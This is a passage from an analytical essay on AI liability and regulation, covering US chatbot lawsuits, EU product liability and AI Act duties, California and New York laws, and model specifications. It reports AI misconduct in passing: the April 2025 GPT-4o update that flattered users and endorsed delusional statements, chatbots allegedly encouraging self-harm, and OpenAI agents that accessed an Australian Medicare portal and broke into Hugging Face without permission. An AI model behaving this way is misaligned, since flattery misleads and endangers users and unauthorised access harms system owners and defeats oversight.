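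Foreseeability is harder to show when a user harms someone else. The widow of a man who died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University claims that ChatGPT enabled the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. This defence seems stronger than in the Wan case, because a person who asks about guns may be a hunter or a novelist, whereas someone who asks for a schedule to stop an epilepsy drug has stated the dangerous plan. The gunman's conversations with ChatGPT could weaken the defence if they revealed his intentions.

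Some early victories for families are also narrow. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. The dispute was about whether this suit could continue alongside another over the mother's death, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen the deaths.

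### Speech or design?

Developers in the United States can also argue that a chatbot's answers are speech. Character.AI argued in *Garcia* that its users have a constitutional right to receive them. The judge let the company raise its users' rights but was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post, may be less useful to developers, because their own model writes the answers.

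Families try to avoid both defences by suing over a product's design rather than its content. This has worked against Meta and YouTube, which a Californian jury found negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features that harmed a young user. The judge upheld the verdict in June. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform", as quoted in Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal.

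The distinction is much harder to apply to a chatbot. A court can consider endless scrolling without reading any posts, but the Wan family's complaint is largely about what ChatGPT wrote. ChatGPT's alleged tendency to agree with users is a design feature that appears only in its words. Critics of these suits reasonably fear that developers will respond by making chatbots refuse to discuss suicide or medication at all, which would also affect people who use the information safely. Courts could reduce this danger by asking for specific precautions, such as interrupting a conversation when someone describes seizures, instead of treating every harmful sentence as a defect.

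State governments can sue too, and they needn't show that a company should have foreseen one person's death. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the central allegation is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. If the states prove this, OpenAI's liability may depend more on what it told its customers than on what it could predict.

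### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) would help the hospital widow considerably. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs older products.

The new directive settles one American argument by counting software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or over the internet, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity. If the hospital were in Lisbon, the widow would have to prove that the agent was defective, that her husband suffered harm and that the defect caused it. She would not have to prove that the developer was careless or could have foreseen his death.

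Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other factors, how a product's ability to keep learning after release affects its safety. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This largely contradicts the argument that a learning machine's independence excuses its maker. Manufacturers can ordinarily escape liability by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they put the product on the market, but not if the defect comes from software or updates that were still under their control.

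The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. If the widow presents enough evidence to make her case plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test records. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the agent was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she shows that they are likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions. The rules have some of the same effects as Rane's presumptions, but they depend on a plausible claim of injury instead of a general distrust of AI.

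Developers still have one defence based on unpredictability. A manufacturer is not liable if the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" made it impossible to discover the defect, both when the product reached the market and during any later period in which the manufacturer still controlled it. The standard is demanding because it doesn't matter what the developer itself knew or could afford to find out. It resembles Zhou and colleagues' proposed test of whether any conceivable diligent method would have predicted the harm.

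Whether the defence succeeds also depends on how the defect is described. Any competent tester could have discovered that the agent misread nurses' informal notes, even if perhaps no scientist could have discovered in advance that it would misread "can't wait to go home". The broader description seems better, so the defence should rarely succeed for failures of a familiar kind. It might succeed for something like the cooperation among OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face attack, at least the first time it happened. Member states may restrict the defence under certain conditions, and some had already removed it under the old directive, so the same failure could lead to compensation in one country but not in another.

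The position of chatbots is less certain. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer might argue the same about a chatbot's medical advice. The comparison isn't very good, since a newspaper prints what a columnist wrote, while the chatbot's software generates the advice and adapts it to the reader. But until a court decides, a European family in the position of Wan's parents can't be sure the directive would help them.

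The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss, such as childcare payments a parent loses because a benefits chatbot made a mistake.

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and claimants sue under that national law. If a country is late, claimants there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

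The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The Lisbon widow therefore has to prove carelessness under Portuguese law if she wants to sue the hospital for relying on the agent without supervision, and she has to do so without the help the proposal would have given her.

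## Which rules require predictable behaviour before any harm occurs?

Courts mostly award compensation after an injury, but other rules can require a developer to test a system, publish information about it or keep it off the market even if it has never hurt anyone. The most detailed of these rules are in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. California, New York and Illinois have narrower laws. Rules and proposals for medical devices and weapons deal with unpredictable behaviour more directly.

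Suppose a Spanish supermarket chain buys a program that ranks job applicants. The AI Act classifies the program as high-risk because it affects people's employment. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, other high-risk areas include education, essential services, law enforcement, and safety components of products such as medical devices. The developers of these systems (the Act calls them providers) have much stricter duties than someone who sells a program for writing poems.

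### Finding out how a system behaves

Article 9 of the Act requires the hiring program's developer to manage its risks throughout its life. The developer must start with "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 9*). One such risk is that the program marks down parents who took several years off work. The developer must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a manager running the program on current staff to decide whom to dismiss.

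Some problems will surprise everyone. For example, the program might give low marks to CVs laid out in two columns. Article 9 doesn't require the developer to have predicted this, but it does require the developer to examine data from real use for other risks. Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or by giving customers adequate technical information.

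The developer must also test the program before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This wording suits trained models because it allows for occasional failures, provided the developer sets a maximum failure rate beforehand. For a hiring program, the developer might decide that rewording a CV without changing its content should move an applicant on or off the shortlist in fewer than 1% of cases.

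The number of tests then matters a great deal. Suppose the true rate is exactly 1%, so the program just misses the threshold. The chance that it gets through $n$ independent tests without a failure is $0.99^n$:

$$0.99^{50}\approx0.61\qquad\qquad 0.99^{300}\approx0.05$$

A developer that runs 50 tests will see no failures 61% of the time, compared with 5% for one that runs 300. Article 9 sets neither the threshold nor the number of tests. It requires only in general terms that both suit the program's purpose, so a developer can comply on paper with a test the program was very unlikely to fail.

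General-purpose models have separate rules. Article 55 applies to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including tests in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The wording comes from *Article 55*, a copy of the article hosted by the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

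A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to comply. Those that don't sign it must show the European Commission that they comply by other adequate means. The Code's rules on dangerous models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require signatories to do open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours" as well as standard tests. This is valuable because a standard test can only find a failure that somebody thought of. Signatories must also estimate how probable and how severe each risk is, and forecast when they will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any of their existing ones. They may give the forecast as a probability distribution.

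So the Code contains a literal duty to predict, but only for a few very serious dangers. Signatories always have to assess four risks: loss of human control, large cyberattacks, large-scale harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also have to look for other systemic risks, but a chatbot inventing a refund policy is unlikely to count. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

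### Telling regulators and customers

The hiring developer has to tell the supermarket how accurate its program is. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the instructions to state both the level of accuracy and the "relevant accuracy metrics". The metrics matter because "90% accurate" might mean that the program agreed with experienced recruiters about 90% of applicants, or that 90% of the people it recommended were still in the job a year later.

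For the most capable general-purpose models, much of the information goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Before a signatory releases a model, it must write a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. It must update the report if the model or its use changes in ways that undermine the explanation. The public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

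The report must include a behaviour specification with the model's principles, their order of priority, the topics the model should refuse and its standing instructions. The Code doesn't state how detailed the specification has to be. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) argues that it should contain every detail that could significantly affect systemic risk, because the specification is meant to help the AI Office judge the developer's precautions. For example, a rule against helping people obtain nuclear weapons should make clear whether the model may explain how such weapons work.

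Chan proposes that developers resolve only the significant conflicts between principles. OpenAI's Model Spec has more than 30 principles, and even 30 make 435 pairs. His proposal is sensible, but it means that a specification can satisfy the Code and still leave most everyday cases unresolved.

California relies almost entirely on disclosure. Its Senate Bill 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the law mainly requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and not lie about those risks or about whether they follow their framework.

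SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, would have required extensive testing before and after release, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes SB 53 as having "no rigid testing regime". SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with at least $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the European threshold.

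A developer could therefore comply by publishing a framework that promises few tests and then carrying out those few. Because the framework would be public, customers and journalists could at least compare it with competitors' frameworks.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also combines published safety protocols with incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits. An auditor can check whether a company did what its framework describes, but if the framework commits the company to very little, a clean audit gives a customer little information about the model.

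At the federal level, the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a signatory can abandon its commitments without breaking the law. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could all help a company notice problems earlier.

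### Keeping a system off the market

Testing and disclosure don't protect job applicants if a developer can find a serious problem, disclose it and sell the program anyway. The AI Act therefore also contains a duty to confine. Under Article 9, the risk that remains after all precautions must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The developer should first reduce risks through design, then control those it can't eliminate, and give customers information and, where appropriate, training. If the hiring program still ranks disabled applicants unfairly after these steps, disclosing the problem in the manual isn't enough to comply.

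The Code of Practice is more explicit about uncertainty. Its signatories may go ahead with a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must restrict, withhold or withdraw it as necessary. Their judgement must include a safety margin that takes account of factors such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

That phrase could prove one of the most useful in the Code. OpenAI's forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator was too low by a factor of about 21. A company that made errors of that size in forecasting a systemic risk would need a very wide margin the next time, while a company with a better record could justify a narrower one. Better forecasting would then let a company release models it would otherwise have to hold back. But the Code doesn't specify how wide the margin should be, and the company that wants to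 release the model proposes it.

### Medical devices and weapons

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device ordinarily needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change. A program that improves with new data could therefore need repeated reviews. A change in the law at the end of 2022 allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they might have.

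The plan for a program that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on photographs from new cameras, provided that it still finds at least 90% of cases in a fixed set of test images and doesn't raise more false alarms than before. If a retrained version finds only 88%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Doctors can therefore know the limits within which the program will change, even though nobody knows the new weights beforehand.

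This is a good model for narrow systems. It would work for the hiring program too, if the developer promised not to release an update that treats reworded CVs less consistently. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which has no single task and no fixed set of correct answers. A plan also covers only the changes and side effects that the manufacturer thought of.

In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that governments ban those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon can work predictably and still have unpredictable effects. A landmine explodes when someone steps on it, but the soldier who lays it can't tell whether that will be an enemy or a farmer. An autonomous weapon would have the same problem if it recognised vehicles perfectly but was sent into an area where nobody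 knew which ones were carrying civilians.

This proposal is the clearest demand for predictability itself in any of these fields, but it is not yet law. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so a few can block an agreement that most want. The current group of experts has a mandate to work on elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in November 2026. By October, the talks had not produced a binding ban.

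Even supporters of a ban would have to decide how much predictability is enough and who checks it. An army may keep its test results secret from the people most at risk. Still, the Red Cross seems right to make predictability a condition of use here, because nobody can undo a mistaken attack and the people it kills had no chance to refuse the risk. Few commercial systems pose risks like these, so the demand doesn't extend to a program that ranks supermarket job applicants.

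### Reporting surprises

Testing can't find every problem, so some rules also require developers to report what went wrong. These reports fall under both the duty to answer, because they explain an incident, and the duty to disclose, because they help others prevent similar ones. Reporting deadlines vary widely.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
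| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

The Code also asks for a root cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, and a final report within 60 days after the company resolves it. A report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, and it shouldn't be, because that would give companies more reason not to report incidents.

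In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report about it in September, at least two months later. European and Californian rules don't protect Australian portals as such, but the case is a good test of what a duty to report would have to cover.

If access like this counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code would require a report within five days of the company learning that its model was involved. If OpenAI had known at the end of June, the report would have been due in early July. If it had found out only in September, from old records, a report that month could still have been on time. A reporting deadline is therefore little use unless the company also has to monitor what its agents do. The Code partly deals with this by requiring signatories to keep track of relevant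 information before anything goes wrong, because they may otherwise lose or overwrite it.

It is also unclear which incidents are serious enough to report. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting open. California's definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it might not cover an agent that looked around a health portal without hurting anyone. This seems a mistake, because an agent that enters a government system without permission gives its developer important evidence of what it may do next time, even if it does no damage. Reporting such near misses would be a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent, although a rule that covered every odd action by every agent would send the regulator too many trivial reports.

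Another weakness is that the reports go to government bodies. Under the Code, they go to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities in the EU, and under SB 53, to California's Office of Emergency Services. The organisation that runs the portal may need the information most urgently, because it has to find out what the agent saw and close the gap the agent used. A good duty to report surprises would also require telling the people affected, wherever they live.

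Models that a company uses only internally may also escape some of these duties. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. OpenAI attributes most of the Hugging Face attack to a research model that it never meant to release, so it could argue that Article 55 didn't apply to that model. California's rules are better on paper, because large developers must send the state a quarterly assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. But a quarterly assessment would probably have come too late to stop OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face only two weeks after a security tool raised an alarm.

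### Which rules already apply?

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Most were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as the hiring program, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* gives the same dates for the rules on accuracy and consistency. White & Case explain that the delay gives businesses more time to understand technical standards and guidelines, many of which are still unfinished.

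This is a fair reason for some delay, because "an appropriate level of accuracy" means little until someone works out how to measure it. The developer is free to run the tests now, but the supermarket can keep using the program in the meantime, and an applicant the program wrongly rejects in early 2027 gets no help from Article 9 or 15.

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a developer to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that it can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

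*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the European Commission's "first tool of choice" and adds that most of the relevant companies have signed the Code. If discussions fail, the Commission can restrict a model or have the developer withdraw it. The EU can therefore now enforce a duty to confine against the developers of the most capable models, though only for systemic risks.

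### Predictability, or only the effort to predict?

Most of these rules require effort. The hiring developer must look for reasonably foreseeable risks but need not foresee all of them. A developer under Article 55 must use state-of-the-art tests, and may still have complied if those tests miss something. SB 53 requires even less, since it leaves the tests largely to the developer.

Article 15 comes closest to requiring a result. High-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level, and must "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. If a system keeps learning after sale, the developer must reduce the risk that the system's biased outputs become its future training data. Otherwise, the hiring program might train on data about a workforce it had selected, and learn to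 predict that people unlike that workforce won't do well at the company.

But a program can perform consistently and still be unpredictable. This one could judge 90% of applicants correctly every month without anyone being able to tell which ones it misjudges. And if its accuracy did fall from 90% to 70% in the spring, the developer might still have the defence that no known method would have kept it stable. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the Act, ties these requirements to the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". It is uncertain how far courts will accept this defence, because the article itself doesn't make consistency depend on how hard the developer tried.

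A rule that required only predictability would be a bad one, since a hiring program that rejected every applicant would satisfy it. Even a rule that also required accuracy might keep useful systems from people who would be better off with them.

The Code's safety margin seems a better approach. It lets a company release a model whose behaviour is partly unpredictable, but the more uncertain the company is, the lower the estimated risk has to be. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* similarly proposes that requirements for high-risk systems, such as human oversight and robustness, should depend on how severe and how uncertain the risks are. Under this approach, the hiring developer wouldn't have to predict every ranking, but if it couldn't tell which applicants the program was likely to misjudge, it would have to make sure that a person read the rejected applications.

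### Do such rules reward paperwork?

A company can produce hundreds of pages about its risks without learning anything about its model. Rules that require effort are easy to satisfy with such paperwork, because an inspector can confirm that a document exists much faster than they can judge how carefully its author thought. These rules may also favour large companies that can afford compliance departments. Latham & Watkins warn that the Code's detailed instructions on compliance and audit structures may conflict with the way companies already work. A small developer with one good tester might do better to have that person spend their time testing instead of filling in forms.

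This objection is serious, especially where nobody checks the documents against the model. The AI Office may have too few people to do this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the Office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The objection is not decisive, because the Commission can now test the models as well as read what companies write. The Code also requires companies to hand over at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only the flattering ones. But if a model misbehaved in 10% of a test's cases, a random sample of five would include at least one of them only $1-0.9^5\approx41\%$ of the time. A sample of 50 would include one over 99% of the time. The AI Office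 can ask for more than five, and probably should do so routinely.

For a rare disaster, a regulator has to judge the company's preparations, because the first result may be the disaster itself. For frequent, small harms, waiting for results works tolerably well and avoids the paperwork of regulating effort. If a navigation app often sends drivers the wrong way, for example, they will stop using it.

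The written record is also much more useful if it contains predictions that can turn out wrong. Suppose the hiring developer writes that rewording a CV changes the shortlist in fewer than 1% of cases, and the supermarket later finds that it does so in 6%. The gap shows that the developer's tests were poor, and nobody has to judge how sincerely it carried them out. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish both their forecasts and the actual rates. A regulator could require this for high-risk systems and then focus most of its inspections on the companies whose forecasts were least accurate.

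## What may users rely on when a developer publishes a specification or changes a model?

Some customers plan around what a developer publishes about its model, and around the behaviour they have seen from it. Either kind of plan can fail, because the model may not behave as the documents describe, and the developer may replace it.

Suppose a diabetes clinic uses a language model to turn nurses' notes into letters that tell patients how much insulin to take. Before choosing the model, the clinic's manager read the developer's behaviour specification. She then tried the model on 400 old notes, found a wrong dose in six of the letters, and decided to have a nurse check every letter before it went out.

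### Descriptions, aims and commitments

Whether a specification amounts to a promise depends on the sentence. "The model gives the dose in the nurse's note" is a description, and it is false if the model often gives a different dose. "We are training the model to give the dose in the note" states an aim, and it can be true even if the model gets some doses wrong. "We will tell customers before we change how the model handles doses" is a commitment, which the developer breaks if it makes the change without telling them first.

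Most of OpenAI's Model Spec states aims. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) describes its models' "intended behavior" and admits that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the document. The document also lists wrong medication doses among the mistakes a model might make. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that it usually writes the Model Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead. A manager who took it as a description of the current model would therefore be mistaken.

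But OpenAI also makes commitments there, mostly about its own conduct. For example, it promises never to use its standing instructions to make ChatGPT intentionally less objective. Anthropic's constitution is similar. Anthropic calls it a description of its intentions, warns that Claude may fall short of them, and expects to revise the document in important ways. It also promises to be open about how Claude's behaviour departs from those intentions.

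| Statement | Kind | What would make it false or break it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution "directly shapes Claude's behavior" | Description | Training that made no real use of the constitution |
| The Model Spec sets out "intended behavior" | Aim | OpenAI secretly intending something else |
| OpenAI won't use standing instructions to make ChatGPT less objective | Commitment | One such instruction, given on purpose |
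| Anthropic will be open about gaps | Commitment | Finding a serious gap and hiding it |

As the second row shows, a statement of an aim can be false. Lord Justice Bowen, an English judge, said in 1885 that the state of someone's mind is as much a fact as the state of their digestion. If OpenAI's staff were secretly training a model to keep people chatting to increase revenue, the company's published statement of its aims would be false, even if the model behaved well in other ways.

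Stated aims also create some moral obligations, even though they aren't promises. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that we must take care not to lead people into reasonable but false expectations if they are likely to lose a lot by relying on them. If we have carelessly done so, he argued, we must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning is often enough. The same reasoning applies to specifications. OpenAI wants readers to be able to "form accurate expectations about behavior" from the Model Spec, so it should correct those expectations when it learns they are wrong, though this doesn't mean every reply must match the document.

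Some critics think the language of these documents encourages false expectations. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* warns that broad ethical language can create "misleading expectations about behavior and governance". Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, argue that Anthropic's appeal to constitutionalism may obscure who holds power over an AI system's behaviour and who is accountable for it. The objection to the word "constitution" is reasonable, because a country's constitution limits its government, while Anthropic's mainly guides a product and Anthropic can rewrite it. Anthropic does state clearly at the start that the document describes its intentions, but only people who read the opening will see this.

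### When a gap is unlawful

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive trade practices. Under its 1983 policy on deception, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company did not intend to.

A specification that openly states aims probably passes this test, even if the model breaks some of its rules, but a sales page might fail it. Suppose a developer advertises that its model "always" gives the dose in the note, but its own tests show that the model does so 95% of the time. The advertising is false on a point that matters to buyers, and an admission in the specification would do little to correct it, because few buyers would look there.

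European law similarly distinguishes firm commitments from aspirational ones. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company that claims to follow a code of conduct can mislead consumers by breaking it, but only if the commitment it broke is firm and verifiable. The Model Spec may not count as such a code, since most of it governs a model's behaviour and not a company's commercial practices, though OpenAI's undertakings about its own conduct come closer to qualifying.

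Buyers can also complain that a product doesn't match its description. American sales law treats a seller's factual statement about goods as a warranty if it was part of the basis of the bargain, but a chatbot subscription may not count as goods. The EU's Directive 2019/770 avoids this problem because it covers digital services as well as digital content. It entitles consumers to the qualities that are normal for such a service and that they can reasonably expect, taking into account public statements, including those by companies earlier in the supply chain. If a patient subscribes to a diet app that runs on someone else's model, the developer's public claims about the model could count against the app's seller, unless the seller can show, for example, that it couldn't reasonably have known about them.

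### What disclaimers change

Developers use their terms of service to limit such claims. OpenAI, for example, warns in its terms that answers may be inaccurate and that people should not treat them as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice. It also offers the service "as is", meaning without any warranty of quality.

The clinic bought the model as a business, so terms like these may decide most disputes about a wrong dose. Consumers in the EU have more protection. Under Directive 2019/770, a seller can offer less than the normal quality only if it tells the consumer specifically what falls short and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this. A general warning in the terms would probably not be enough.

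Even a valid disclaimer covers only what it mentions. If a developer has promised six months' notice before it withdraws a model, a disclaimer that answers may be wrong doesn't excuse it from giving that notice.

### Would developers publish less?

If courts treated every rule in a specification as a guarantee, OpenAI would often be in breach, since GPT-5.4 Thinking failed about one in eight of the company's own compliance tests. Its lawyers might advise it to publish only a few vague sentences, or nothing. The clinic's manager would then lose the document that helped her decide what to test.

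This is a good reason not to treat aims as guarantees. It is a much weaker reason to excuse false statements of intention or broken commitments, because a company can be honest and keep its word even if it can't fully control its model. American securities law shows one way to encourage publication. A company can give investors a forecast without guaranteeing it, provided it identifies the statement as a forecast and names the important factors that could make it wrong. A similar rule could protect developers that publish their aims together with how often their models meet them.

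Vagueness is harder to prevent. A developer could replace a precise rule about doses with "be careful about health", and nobody could show that the model had broken the new rule. Customers with enough money at stake can ask for precise terms in their contracts, but a patient with a chatbot subscription can't negotiate them.

People who rely on a specification also have to notice when it changes. OpenAI has said that it won't announce every update to the Model Spec in a blog post, though it planned to keep new versions in a public repository. The repository lets users check what the document contained on a given date, but it is less helpful to the clinic manager, who read the document once in March and has little time to check for updates.

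### The update that flattered people

A model can change while its specification stays the same. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that the update endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

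The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and with a small group of users who tried it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. One likely cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people tend to reward agreement.

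By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The Model Spec already discouraged flattery, so OpenAI couldn't plausibly describe it as a matter of taste. OpenAI also used the document to explain where its tests had fallen short. But the Model Spec alone probably didn't make the episode deceptive under the FTC's test, because OpenAI had stated an aim, missed it by accident and corrected the mistake within days. The case against it would be much stronger if it had left the update in place for a year while telling customers that its models don't flatter.

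Users got two sudden changes in less than a week. The second, a return to the earlier version, hardly needed advance notice. The fault was in the update itself and in how OpenAI handled it. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so the company didn't announce it in advance, and the release notes lacked detail. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, and users can check whether it keeps that promise.

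### The removal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that consumers had no notice period. The older models disappeared from each account as soon as it received GPT-5. GPT-5 also automatically chose an underlying model to answer each question, and Willison thought this made its responses much less predictable.

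Businesses kept more access to the models. VentureBeat reported that Enterprise customers could still use all of them, and that OpenAI had no plans to withdraw older ones from its API, the interface other companies use to build on them.

Many consumers were upset. Some had used GPT-4o for creative work and found that GPT-5 changed how they wrote, while others had confided in GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes by someone who felt that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and accused OpenAI of a "bait-and-switch". On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to bring the model back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August, all paying users had it again, and VentureBeat reported that he had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

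OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. Its reasons were that newer models now had the qualities people had asked for and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share may understate how many people cared, because it may include free users, who couldn't choose the model. The #keep4o movement, a campaign by users and developers, accused OpenAI in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) of breaking its promises, including the one about notice.

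Fifteen days' notice seems too short to satisfy the pledge, although "plenty" is vague and OpenAI could argue that subscribers had known since August that it was watching how many people used the model. OpenAI gives API customers about that much notice for preview models, which it advises them not to use for critical work unless they can switch quickly. A longer transition was evidently possible, since OpenAI says business and education customers could keep GPT-4o in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement.

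The case for keeping GPT-4o also had limits. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and the suit over Bowen Wan's death concerns the same model. Willison reports that the academic Casey Fiesler found the issue ethically complicated, because a chatbot should be careful with people who rely on it for personal advice, yet losing that advice without warning may also hurt them. Earlier changes to GPT-4o also complicate the claim to continuity, since OpenAI had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year under the same name.

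### Losing a companion

Research on Replika, an AI companion app, gives some idea of how such a loss affects users. In February 2023, its maker, Luka, removed erotic role play, and many users found that companions they had treated as partners now rejected them. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

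In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found that the change made customers feel that their companion had lost its identity. The more strongly customers felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. Experiments supported this explanation. In a further study, users reported feeling closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend.

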